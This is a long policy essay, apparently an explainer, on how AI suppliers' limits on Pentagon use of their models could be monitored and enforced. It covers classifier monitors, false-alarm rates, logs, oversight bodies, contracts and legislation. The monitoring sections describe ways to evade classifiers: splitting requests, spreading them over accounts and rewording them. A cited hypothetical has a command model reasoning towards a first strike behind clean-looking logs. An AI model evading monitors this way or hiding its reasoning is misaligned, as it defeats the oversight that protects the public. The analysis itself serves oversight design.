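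A supplier's limit therefore has a drawback whether or not the Pentagon can easily switch to another model. If it can, the limit does not threaten the country's defence, but it does not protect anyone from surveillance either. If it can't, the limit works, but a private company is deciding what the armed forces may do. Anthropic's refusal kept its own product out of uses it thought wrong, but could not prevent the government from pursuing those uses.

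Suppliers in other countries have different degrees of freedom to set limits. Constantin notes that a European company that refused a military customer would have to rely on its contract, because the EU's AI Act excludes purely military systems. A Chinese company has even less freedom, because a 2017 law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

### Leaving the line to Congress

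Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that Congress should set the limits, rather than the company or the Pentagon. This position shares the Pentagon's premise that elected people should decide, but that premise supports leaving the decision to Congress at least as much as to an unelected defence secretary. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces and control their budget.

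A statute would also avoid the suppliers' dilemma, because it would apply to whichever model the Pentagon bought. Officials could not escape it by switching companies, and no company would need to hold out against its largest customer. Congress could settle the narrower legal question too, by amending the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk to specify whether malice is required.

One objection is that Congress may not act. It has not renewed Section 702 or voted on the bills to restrict data purchases. Legislators know less about the models than the companies do, and less about operations than the Pentagon does. They could hold hearings to learn from both, but a law that takes two years to pass may describe obsolete models. A ban on an outcome, such as compiling files on Americans without individual suspicion, would stay relevant longer than a ban on a technique.

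Congress can also write weak limits. A statute that required "appropriate" human judgment would require no more than Directive 3000.09 already does. Someone also has to interpret even a clear statute, and the phone records programme began as an interpretation of a law Congress had passed. To prevent a repeat, Congress would have to require agencies to show their legal interpretations to its committees and give someone the right to challenge those interpretations in court. A president might still claim that some limits interfere with the powers of the commander-in-chief.

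People who want Congress to decide must accept that it might allow what Anthropic refuses. If Congress debated the purchase and analysis of Americans' location records and expressly permitted both, Anthropic could no longer say that the law had failed to keep up. It could still decline to sell, as Pfizer did, but only because its conscience forbade the sale or it thought its model unsafe.

Until Congress acts, either the Pentagon or its supplier has to set the default limits on use. The Pentagon's default is existing law, which seems right for most military work because a company should not be able to bargain over which wars it approves of. A supplier has a stronger case for limiting mass surveillance of Americans, because people who are wrongly watched may never find out, and they are the voters who are supposed to hold the government to account. The Pentagon, meanwhile, can buy another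 model within months if a supplier is wrong to refuse. A supplier takes little power from elected government if it publishes a narrow limit on such surveillance, grants no exceptions by telephone and drops the limit if Congress decides otherwise. This reasoning is weaker for weapons, since an army that lacks a tool may lose people before it finds a replacement.

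## How a breach would be noticed

Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it could not directly check whether the Pentagon kept to the company's two limits on Claude. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. According to the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The monitor could therefore have recorded signs of a breach without anyone at Anthropic knowing.

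A supplier in this position can ask questions, but asking can damage its relationship with the Pentagon. The question an Anthropic executive reportedly asked about the Venezuela raid became one of the Pentagon's reasons for distrusting the company. In Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with Palantir beyond technical matters. Whichever account is right, other suppliers have learned that the Pentagon may hold a question against them.

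Each kind of breach would leave different evidence.

| Limit | Likely evidence of a breach | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass domestic surveillance | Invoices from data brokers; joined databases; a jump in the amount of text a model reads | The agency and its auditors; the supplier, if it runs the model |
| Autonomous weapons | Strikes with no recorded approval; the weapon's settings | Commanders; the company that wrote the weapon's software; an enemy who recovers the wreckage |
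| AI in nuclear decisions | A model's text in a warning or briefing; changed launch procedures | A small number of officers with special clearances |
| Automated judgments on people | Decisions signed seconds apart; identical reasons in many files | The agency and its auditors; the people affected, if they get the reasons |

A person facing deportation knows about it, and a lawyer can demand the reasons. But if a model compiles a file on someone from purchased records, only an insider or an auditor is likely to notice.

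### What OpenAI can check

OpenAI claims to have solved the problem Anthropic had. In its account of its Pentagon agreement, OpenAI wrote that the way it supplies its models lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". To do this, it relies on keeping the models in the cloud, on staff with security clearances, and on its own classifiers, programs that check the models' traffic for signs of forbidden use.

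This is an improvement on a monitor whose scores the supplier can't read. But the Pentagon's definition of a fully autonomous weapon doesn't depend on where the software runs, so OpenAI was wrong to argue that such weapons "would require edge deployment". A drone could send pictures to a data centre, receive the model's choice of target and attack it. The link would add a delay and an enemy could jam it, so this would work badly at a heavily defended front, though it could work well over a road in a country without jammers.

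A breach would also be hard for OpenAI to notice. Suppose the model has to pick out the missile launcher in a picture of ten vehicles. The model gets the same request whether an officer will approve the strike or the drone will fire at once, because approval happens later, in another company's software. OpenAI could require that software to send back a record of each approval, but it would then have to trust the record.

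Single requests in surveillance work are just as ambiguous, and someone who wants to hide a large project can split it into dull pieces.

The volume of use is harder to disguise. If an agency had a model read one file on each of the 270 million adults in the United States over 90 days, it would send three million requests a day. On a network that normally handles one million, traffic would quadruple, and the supplier could see this on its meter without reading any prompts. But reading one file on each of 50,000 activists would add only 5 per cent to one day's traffic, which nobody would notice.

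Cleared staff can look more closely, within limits. A clearance normally gives access only to the secrets a person needs for a particular job. An engineer who maintains the servers may not be allowed to read the prompts, and staff who can read them may not know which operation they are for. An employee who recognised a breach could not lawfully describe it to a newspaper or to managers who lack clearance. A 1998 law gives intelligence employees and contractors a route to Congress through an inspector general, but OpenAI's board might never learn what the employee had seen. In its account of the agreement, OpenAI did not explain whether its staff may read prompts or whom they may tell about what they see.

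The White House has since made independent checking harder. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that NSPM-11 requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially modify a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety stack and can update its classifiers, but an update that blocks more requests arguably degrades the system, so officials could claim a right to veto it. The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, which gives suppliers a financial reason not to look closely for breaches.

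### A thousand alarms a day

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when breaches are rare. Suppose users send a million requests a day, of which 10 breach a limit, and the classifier catches 95 per cent of the breaches and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other requests. Each day it would flag about 1,000 harmless requests and nine or ten breaches.

- Real alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
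- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

That makes about 1,010 alarms a day, of which 9 or 10 are real. The classifier also misses a breach every two days, or about 180 a year. The number of people needed to review the alarms depends on how long each one takes.

| Minutes per alarm | Hours of review a day | Full-time reviewers, at 1,800 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 168 | 34 |
| 30 | 505 | 102 |
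| 60 | 1,010 | 205 |

These reviewers would need clearances for whatever they read. Ten minutes may be enough to decide that a bomb disposal team's question about explosives isn't a breach. Finding out why an analyst wanted a list of names will take longer, because the reviewer would have to question the analyst's office, which may refuse to answer a contractor.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognised 90 per cent of the real breaches and wrongly upheld 2 per cent of the false alarms, they would report about 29 breaches a day. Of those reports, 20 would be wrong, and the Pentagon would soon stop taking them seriously.

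OpenAI could do better by counting alarms for each user. Suppose the million requests come from 100,000 people who send ten each. If false alarms fell at random, one of them would set off three or more in a day only about once every 12 weeks. An analyst who sent all ten forbidden requests in a day would set off nine or ten. In practice, the bomb disposal team would trigger alarms every morning, but a reviewer would need to check its work only once. A careful offender could still spread the requests over many accounts.

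Counting by user works for surveillance, which takes many requests. It helps much less with a single dangerous request, such as one for the design of a pathogen, because the classifier has only one chance to catch it. A supplier might therefore accept more false alarms on biology than on surveillance. These figures are invented, and the real ones could be much worse. Users learn which wording gets through, and a classifier that misses one request will probably miss others like it.

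### Who should keep the logs

Some people want suppliers to have less power to check how their models are used. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a supplier can shape military decisions by changing its model, building refusals into it or threatening to withdraw it. They want the state to control the restrictions, the choice of version and the logs, and to treat every model as replaceable. Their design would record the prompts, the model version, the rules triggered, each human intervention and the result of the action.

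Wei and Shu argue for their log but have not built a working system. The log would be better evidence than anything OpenAI's classifiers can collect, because it would show whether a person approved a strike and what happened next, which a model's supplier normally can't see. The drawback is that the organisation under suspicion would keep the evidence. NSPM-11 has the same drawback, since it brings the testing of models inside the government and makes commanders responsible for how their forces use the models. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supports giving commanders this responsibility, but warns that it works only if the people in charge respect institutional checks.

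Someone outside the chain of command would therefore need to read a government log. Several US bodies could do this, but most are weaker than they were in 2024.

### The Pentagon's inspector general

The DoW Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, employs more than 1,750 people and can examine classified programmes. It is probably the only American overseer with enough staff to audit the logs of a model that a million people use. On 29 June 2026 it announced an evaluation to follow up on recommendations about AI, without specifying which uses of AI the evaluation would cover (DoW Office of Inspector General, 2026).

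The office can still investigate the department's leaders. In December 2025 it reported that Hegseth had used the Signal messaging app on a personal device to share details of air strikes in Yemen that matched emails marked secret. But *Summary and Explanation of the DoD Inspector General Report (DODIG-2026-021)* says the app's auto-delete setting had erased some of the records. The inquiry began only because an official had accidentally added a journalist to the chat, and it took more than eight months. A model's logs could disappear in the same way unless a rule requires agencies to keep them.

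The office's independence is also in doubt. President Trump dismissed its head, Robert Storch, in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. That autumn Hegseth ordered changes to how the military handles complaints. Nextgov's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025) reports that staff must now judge within seven days whether a complaint is credible before they investigate. If the complaint is about a classified model, the logs may take longer than that to obtain. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Orders IG Overhaul Sparks Oversight Alarm* adds that officials will track people who file repeated or "frivolous" complaints. Hegseth's memo also stresses due process, and the changes may stop malicious complaints from stalling careers for months. But an analyst who has seen only one suspicious request can't prove much, and will hesitate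 to report it if officials track people who file weak complaints.

### The privacy board and the surveillance court

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to check whether counter-terrorism programmes violate Americans' rights. Its members can read classified files, and the board has done much to expose misuse of Section 702. The FBI has admitted, for example, that it improperly searched Section 702 data for people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020.

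The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. President Trump removed Democratic members in 2025, which left only Beth Williams, a Republican. The Record reports that without a quorum the board can't open or close a project, though its staff can continue work it had already approved. It therefore could not begin an inquiry into how agencies use frontier models.

The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) in April, with Beth Williams as the only member listed. According to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), the staff mostly praised the programme and worried that the FBI might be searching Americans' data too little. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report".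 The board replied that it was following rules a full quorum had adopted in October 2024. The staff could be right about the searches, but one member can't provide the disagreement Congress wanted from a bipartisan board.

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling in July. In *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, James (2026) was still urging the court in November 2026 to side with them. Their chances look poor because the Supreme Court found in late June that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. Even if a future president filled every seat, members would know they could be fired for an unwelcome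 inquiry.

The surveillance court's judges have more secure positions. The Congressional Research Service confirms that the court still oversees the Section 702 orders that remained in effect after the law expired. But the court normally hears only the government's side, and it does not supervise purchases from data brokers or collection under Executive Order 12333. A model could use data from either source to profile Americans without any judge seeing the request.

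The public can't easily check the court's work. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Mark Warner, asked the administration this spring to publish the court's March order within 15 days. The order was still secret as of 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

### Congress and the weapons lawyers

Congressional committees have the strongest formal powers of any outside overseer. They can demand documents, question officials under oath and cut off funding. The Senate Armed Services Committee requested the inquiry into Hegseth's messages. But the majority party usually controls subpoenas, so a committee's interest in a breach can depend on which party holds the White House. The members with the best access often support the programmes they oversee. Sledge reports, for example, that Warner has joined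 Jim Himes in pushing for a quick renewal of Section 702.

A legislator who discovers a breach may be unable to tell the public. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law. Secrecy rules kept him from saying that he meant the phone records programme, which the public did not learn about for another two years. Congress could require agencies to report the number and type of blocked or flagged requests to AI models each year, as they already do for some searches of Section 702 data. If the number fell suddenly, legislators would at least have a reason to ask why.

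Pentagon lawyers check whether a new weapon can comply with the law of war before the military uses it. They could identify an autonomous weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians. But they review the weapon's design, not how troops later use it, and they may not keep up with frequent model changes. The Pentagon rarely publishes these reviews, so outsiders can't tell how many AI systems have had one. Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the army and air force in February 2025. Their successors may be just as careful, but the dismissals could discourage them from raising objections.

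### Checks between states

A foreign government would have even less evidence of a breach. Nuclear inspectors can take physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz recall that the Soviet SS-20 missile, which a treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, and that inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Nobody can yet examine an AI model in a way that would convince experts on both sides of what it will do. Even if inspectors could do this, the model's owner might install different software an hour after they left.

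A drone that chooses its own targets can have the same body, camera and motors as one steered by a pilot. Radio silence doesn't prove that a drone is choosing its own targets, because both sides in Ukraine also steer drones through long fibre-optic cables, which emit no radio signal. A drone that attacks after jamming has cut its link is more suspicious, though the pilot may have chosen the target beforehand. Wreckage may contain a computer that could recognise a tank, but finding it doesn't show whether anyone had switched that function on.

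Fujimoto and Benz propose that states agree on which parts of their military AI systems others may inspect, such as the code, the training data, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the logs. Logs look the most useful for limits on use. A state could give its rival a digital fingerprint of each day's log while keeping the log secret. After a disputed strike, it could open that day's log, and the rival could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. The check would not prove that the log was accurate when written or that it covered every weapon.

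An accurate log might also mislead. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command system that displays perfect authentication records while its model reasons towards a first strike. Their hypothetical case shows why a record of the steps people took can't establish how much a model influenced those people.

Another suggestion is to monitor the computing power that armed forces use for AI. This could reveal a large new military data centre, but not whether it was being used to translate documents or to profile a population. It would also miss a drone whose small program runs on a cheap chip.

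A rival may learn more from inspecting procedures than from inspecting software. A government could invite foreign officers to an exercise in which crews approve each target, or show them that two people must act to launch a missile. Crews might drop the procedure in wartime, so the visit could not prove that they would comply later. But a government that wanted to fake the procedure would have to train many soldiers in one version for visitors and another for war, and any of them might reveal the deception.

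Because formal arms control for AI may be premature, Fujimoto and Benz see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, which make each side more predictable without limiting its weapons. Examples include publishing policies, announcing tests and keeping a hotline for accidents. These measures would not detect a secret breach, but other states could compare a published policy with later versions, so a government that quietly deleted a requirement for human approval would have to explain why. A hotline could also help after an accident that looked like an attack, although a government may struggle to explain a model's error if its own engineers don't understand the model.

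The openness that all of these proposals require can expose weaknesses, as Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge. An enemy who saw a log of targeting decisions would learn which disguises had worked. Military AI is also mostly software with civilian uses. Similar problems have kept formal inspections out of the ban on biological weapons for half a century.

Allies have less to fear than rivals do from showing each other their records. Wei and Shu suggest that NATO members standardise their logs and approval steps and let each country choose its own models. A country joining a coalition air campaign could then check whether its partner's officers had really approved their targets. The United States and Russia are unlikely to give each other that kind of access soon. New START, the treaty that capped their nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

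## What happens when a line is crossed

Suppose an engineer with a security clearance discovers that an agency has used a model to profile thousands of Americans. The supplier could cut off the agency's access, a judge could order the agency to stop, or Congress could withhold its funding. Each needs a different kind of proof, which for some may be too secret to use.

### Refusing, blocking and leaving

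A supplier's fastest response is to refuse the request. The supplier can train the model to decline, or run a filter that blocks the request before the model answers. Nobody has to prove a breach afterwards, because the model never did the work. But the user faces no penalty for trying, and can reword the request, split it into harmless-looking parts or take it to another company's model.

The phrase "all lawful purposes" may also limit what a supplier is allowed to refuse. According to thezvi, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over wording because they believed that a supplier who signed such a clause could not legally build filters to block lawful requests. thezvi is not sure they were right. If they were, a supplier could refuse a lawful use only if the contract forbade it. OpenAI's March language on surveillance would then matter more than it seems to, because it would entitle OpenAI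 to block the searches it covers.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that it isn't OpenAI's place to decide what the law allows. He has also said that OpenAI would refuse unconstitutional uses even if the Pentagon considered them legal. thezvi could not reconcile the two statements. They do seem to conflict, since OpenAI would have to decide that a use was unconstitutional before refusing it.

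A supplier can also leave. OpenAI says it could terminate its Pentagon contract if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract". But under the standard disputes clause in federal contracts, a contractor must usually keep working while the two sides argue over the terms. A serious breach by the government may free the contractor to stop, but if a judge later finds no such breach, the contractor is in default. The Pentagon often buys AI under more flexible agreements, so OpenAI may have better terms, but the wording it published has no termination clause.

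A company's threat to leave is also weak because the Pentagon has other suppliers. By June it had signed classified deals with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. A company that left would lose the revenue and, after the supply-chain rulings, might also fear being blacklisted.

### What NSPM-11 takes away from suppliers

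President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 tells agencies to ensure that no company has the "capability" to block, disable, weaken or substantially change an AI system that troops depend on, unless the government knows and approves. There is a good reason for such a rule, since even if a company never means to switch off a model in the middle of a battle, a hacker or a foreign government might get hold of the switch. But The Next Web points out that the rule also applies to a company that has safety concerns about how the military is using its model.

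The order binds agencies, which must secure this protection "through contractual clauses or other means". It doesn't change a contract that OpenAI signed in February, so the Pentagon would have to renegotiate or end it.

Under the memorandum, OpenAI can keep only part of the "full discretion" it claims over its safety stack. It can train refusals into a model before delivery, and if the Pentagon tests and accepts that model, the government has known about the refusals and approved them. But a later update that blocked more requests, such as searches for people who visited a mosque, would need government approval. The memorandum is plainly meant to prevent OpenAI from switching off the whole service during a dispute.

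The word "capability" is also a problem, because any company that runs a model on its own servers can block its use, whatever the company has promised. To comply strictly, the Pentagon would have to run the model itself, and OpenAI would then lose the access it says it uses to verify its limits.

OpenAI's published contract terms predate the memorandum, and neither side appears to have published a later clause that settles the conflict. OpenAI kept its standard restrictions when ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil in August, which suggests that officials will tolerate refusals they know about beforehand. But GenAI.mil handles only unclassified work, so this is weak evidence of how officials would treat refusals in targeting or intelligence.

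The White House also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads this as covering AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). The instruction extends to subcontractors, so a company can't avoid it by supplying its model through Palantir.

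Agencies may end a contract "for default or for convenience". They can end it for convenience even if the company has done nothing wrong, but they generally pay for the work done so far. A company in default can owe the extra cost of a replacement and will find it harder to win later contracts. A company that enforces a restriction the Pentagon agreed to has not defaulted, so officials would probably have to end its contract for convenience and pay for the work done.

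An agency head can waive the ban on a company and keep using it for up to a year at a time if national security requires it. A supplier that the Pentagon can't replace therefore keeps some bargaining power. The agency must report the waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum doesn't require it to tell Congress.

The same policies forbid censorship and unlawful surveillance, so on paper agencies should also drop a company that repeatedly helps them with either. The memorandum sets no penalty for the officials who ask for that help. Their superiors could discipline them, and illegal wiretapping is a crime even for officials. But federal prosecutors answer to the president, who can also pardon offenders.

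### Can a contract freeze the law?

According to thezvi, almost all legal opinions reject OpenAI's claim that its contract locks in today's surveillance and weapons rules. When a contract requires compliance with "applicable" law, that normally means the law in force when somebody acts. Lawyers who want to freeze a rule give its date, and OpenAI's published terms do this only for Directive 3000.09. thezvi thinks OpenAI has a better case for that directive, but considers the directive a weak barrier anyway.

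The most likely change would not need Congress. A president can amend Executive Order 12333 alone, and part of the change could be secret.

A clearly written freeze could have some legal force. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), regulators had promised favourable accounting rules to savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress then abolished those rules. The Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for breaking its promise, but did not restore the old rules. The usual remedy for a contract claim against the federal government is money, and OpenAI would struggle to show that it had lost money because an agency watched more Americans. A freeze would mainly help by giving OpenAI firmer grounds for leaving.

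Describing the forbidden act in the contract itself would be safer, because later changes in the law would not affect the prohibition. OpenAI's March sentence on purchased data comes close to doing this, but the clause it explains begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a change in the law could still affect what is forbidden.

### Why the people affected can rarely sue

The people in an agency's files are not parties to its contract with a supplier, so they generally can't enforce the contract's limits. They can sue over a violation of the Constitution or a statute, but only if they have standing, which requires showing a real injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy.

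In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702. They often spoke with foreigners whom the government was likely to watch, and some had begun flying abroad to talk in person. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court ruled that they had no standing, because their injury was not "certainly impending". The majority listed what would have to happen first:

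1. the government would have to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts;
2. it would have to use Section 702 rather than some other power;
3. the surveillance court would have to approve its procedures;
4. the interception would have to succeed;
5. the plaintiffs' own conversations would have to be among those intercepted.

If each of the five steps were 80 per cent likely and independent, all of them would happen only about a third of the time. The steps were not really independent, since an agency that wants someone's calls will usually find a way to get them. The four dissenters thought the interception very likely. But the plaintiffs could not prove any of it because the targets were secret, and the Court held that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance they merely feared.

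The majority answered that someone else could sue, since prosecutors must notify a defendant when they use evidence from Section 702. It then emerged that prosecutors had not been giving this notice when Section 702 had led them to their evidence. No defendant received notice until October 2013, five years after Congress passed the law.

A person whom a model has profiled from purchased records would have an even harder time. She would have to show that the agency bought the data, that her records were in it, and that somebody asked about her. No general rule requires the agency to tell her, even if it prosecutes her.

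Proof that a file exists may not be enough either. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages because the bureau had sent their reports to outside businesses. It rejected the claims of the other 6,332, whose files had stayed inside the company. A government lawyer could make the same argument about a file that no official had acted on. The person in the file could reply that being spied on is itself an injury, as courts have long recognised for intrusions on privacy.

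Secrecy can end a case even when the facts are partly known. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, sued the National Security Agency over its interception of internet traffic. In 2021 a federal appeals court dismissed the suit because the government could not defend itself without revealing state secrets.

Congress could help by requiring agencies to notify people after an investigation ends, or by letting an independent advocate bring cases before the surveillance court. Notifying some targets, such as suspected spies, would be impractical, but a judge could approve each delay.

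### What Congress has drafted

Members of Congress introduced several bills on military AI in June 2026, and the Senate Armed Services Committee put a version into its defence bill for fiscal 2027. That version largely follows a Democratic bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted, according to Liang.

The Senate bill would write the Pentagon's standard for weapons into law. As quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), it would forbid lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This wording is no clearer than Directive 3000.09, but a defence secretary could no longer remove the standard alone. The bill's technical requirements are firmer. Operators must be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system must record how it selected its targets, which would give investigators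 the evidence they now lack.

The bill would also create a register of failures and near misses. It relies on the Pentagon's testing office to confirm that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but Liang notes that the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

Bloomberg Law reports that the surveillance section would ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, but Liang finds the section less specific than rival Democratic proposals. The word "profile" would help because it covers the single powerful search that OpenAI's contract may miss. But an absolute ban would also stop cameras at a base from checking visitors against a watchlist, so the Pentagon will probably seek exceptions.

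| Measure | Main provisions on AI | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Senate defence bill, S. 4784 | Human judgment over lethal force; limits on surveillance; ban on AI deciding a nuclear launch | Committee reported it on 15 June |
| House defence bill, H.R. 8800 | Review of policy on autonomous weapons and AI targeting; reporting of AI incidents | Full House had passed it by mid-October |
| Gillibrand bill | Would also ban AI in nuclear targeting | Introduced 2 June; Senate committee left the targeting ban out |
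| Schiff bill, S. 4697 | Design and safety requirements for autonomous weapons | Introduced 8 June and sent to committee |

*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) finds that the two defence bills differ considerably in their plans for autonomous systems. In mid-October the Senate version had still passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). A week later the Center for American Progress was still urging members of Congress to include limits on AI (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

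The nuclear clause has the best chance of survival, because members of both parties have sought it and the military would lose little. The surveillance clause looks most likely to be cut, because it would restrict what agencies already do. Any bill the current Congress leaves unfinished in early January must start again in the next one. Democrats will then control both houses and can put stronger text into next year's bill, but President Trump can veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of each house. Congress overrode his veto of the annual defence bill in January 2021. A separate AI bill would have a much poorer chance, because members feel less pressure to pass it.

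### Withholding money

Congress can also withhold money, and the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) includes a mild and a severe way to do so. The mild way holds back part of a budget until officials meet a condition. The Pentagon could spend no more than 85 per cent of the money for an AI programme called Alpha-1 until its AI chief briefs two committees on plans for the department's data platform. This puts pressure on officials without stopping their work, but it penalises them for failing to give a briefing rather than for misusing a model.

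The severe way is to forbid spending on a purpose outright. The same bill bars spending on reducing the number or alert level of America's land-based nuclear missiles. Congress could do the same for AI, for example by barring spending on the use of a model to join purchased records on Americans without individual suspicion. The ban would apply to every supplier, and officials who deliberately broke it could in theory go to prison, although prosecutors are not known to have ever charged anyone under the relevant law. An agency might also hide the work in a larger budget line.

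Congress may still have time to add such a ban to this year's spending law, because the Senate's defence spending bill was a committee draft on 15 November (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense*, 2026).

Congress must learn of a breach before it can punish it, and on 20 November President Trump made breaches harder to discover. He ordered federal contractors to tell the White House about any congressional request concerning their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. A company that disobeys could lose its contracts and be barred from new ones, although these penalties are not automatic (Higham, 2026, *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*).

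The agency under suspicion may now help decide what its supplier can tell investigators, although presidents do have a legitimate claim to some confidential advice. *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority* (Tillipman, 2026) describes contractors as choosing between an immediate threat to their business and later contempt proceedings. Most companies will fear the threat to their business more, because contempt proceedings are slow. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and needed more than two years of litigation and bargaining to get his testimony.

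### Individuals who refuse or report

A soldier, analyst or engineer can refuse to take part, and the refusal takes effect immediately. American service members must disobey an order that is plainly illegal. Military law otherwise presumes that orders are lawful, so a service member who refuses one risks a court-martial, where the judge may find that the order was lawful. A civilian can resign more safely, but the agency will usually find a replacement.

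Reporting a breach has more legal protection, though the protection is patchy. Service members may go to Congress or an inspector general, and employers may not punish them for it. A law on defence contractors protects staff who report a violation of law or gross mismanagement of a contract, and lets them sue if the Pentagon gives them no remedy. That law doesn't cover contracts with intelligence agencies. Separate rules protect staff on those contracts, but these staff must generally rely on inspectors general and agency heads instead of the courts.

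Security clearances leave another gap in protection against retaliation. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an outside board could not second-guess a decision to deny a clearance. A worker who loses a clearance will probably lose the job too, and would have to prove to officials that the clearance was taken away in retaliation.

These whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegality, waste or abuse. Suppose an OpenAI engineer sees an agency run a search that is legal but breaks a limit in OpenAI's contract. The engineer could report it as a contract violation, but it might not count as "gross mismanagement". A legislature could close this gap by protecting reports of any use that a contract forbids.

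The official route can work. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The acting intelligence director at first kept the complaint from Congress, but the inspector general told the intelligence committees about it, and they received it within seven weeks of its filing. Trump dismissed that inspector general the following April. Anyone who takes classified evidence to a newspaper instead risks prosecution, and American courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence.

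The Senate defence bill would require large AI contractors to report on insider threats. It covers companies that hold or seek at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and have spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years, and firms that use their models. Suppliers need to catch spies and thieves, but unless the Pentagon's regulations exempt lawful complaints, a company might also treat an employee who asks awkward questions as a threat.

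### Retaliation between states

If a government crosses a line on weapons, its enemy may do the same. The threat of retaliation helped deter the use of gas on the battlefields of the Second World War. It could also restrain an army that expects to lose more than it gains once both sides use weapons that seek out and attack people. If there were a treaty, a serious breach would also normally entitle the countries it harmed to suspend their own obligations.

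A country whose enemy uses autonomous weapons against its soldiers could retaliate with the same weapons on the battlefield, but the law of war forbids most states from attacking civilians in reprisal. Each retaliation also weakens the line it is meant to defend. An army that wrongly believes its enemy has already used autonomous weapons may also retaliate and become the first to cross the line.

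Reciprocity can't enforce a ban on mass domestic surveillance. If China profiles its own citizens, the United States doesn't punish China by profiling Americans. Other governments can impose trade sanctions or refuse to share intelligence, but these measures also hurt the governments that use them, and they seldom accept that harm for the sake of another country's citizens. Retaliation also can't undo the damage from a nuclear launch.

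### Speed, secrecy and credibility

| Sanction | Speed | Does secrecy weaken it? | Credibility of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or filter refuses | Seconds | No | High, if it recognises the request and no substitute is available |
| Supplier ends the contract | Weeks or months | Partly, because it may be unable to explain why | Low while competitors are waiting |
| Court orders a stop | Weeks to years | Severely | High once a plaintiff has proof |
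| Congress legislates or withholds money | Months to years | Partly, because some members can see secrets | Varies with the majority and the president |
| Official refuses or reports | Minutes to weeks | Refusing, no; reporting, partly | Uncertain, since it depends on personal courage |
| Another state responds in kind | Days to years | Severely | Real for weapons, almost none for surveillance |

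Courts can act quickly when the injury is public. Anthropic, for example, won its first injunction against the government 17 days after it sued. A person named in a secret file may not know the file exists, so the most useful reform for surveillance is probably a funding ban combined with a duty to notify the people affected. A delay of some months is tolerable there because an agency can delete a file, but safeguards against a nuclear launch are useful only if they prevent it.

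Violations involving weapons need a faster response than a court or legislature can give. One possibility is to agree on the consequence in advance. If a system's log showed a strike without the required approval, the software could automatically stop proposing targets until an inspector general had reviewed the case. NSPM-11 would allow this, since it bars suppliers from disabling a system only when the government has not approved the shutdown. The Pentagon would probably raise the serious objection that an enemy who learned to fake such a log entry could switch off American targeting in the middle of a battle. A safer version would switch off only the autonomous mode, so that crews could keep operating by approving each target themselves.

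## How limits set by states have held

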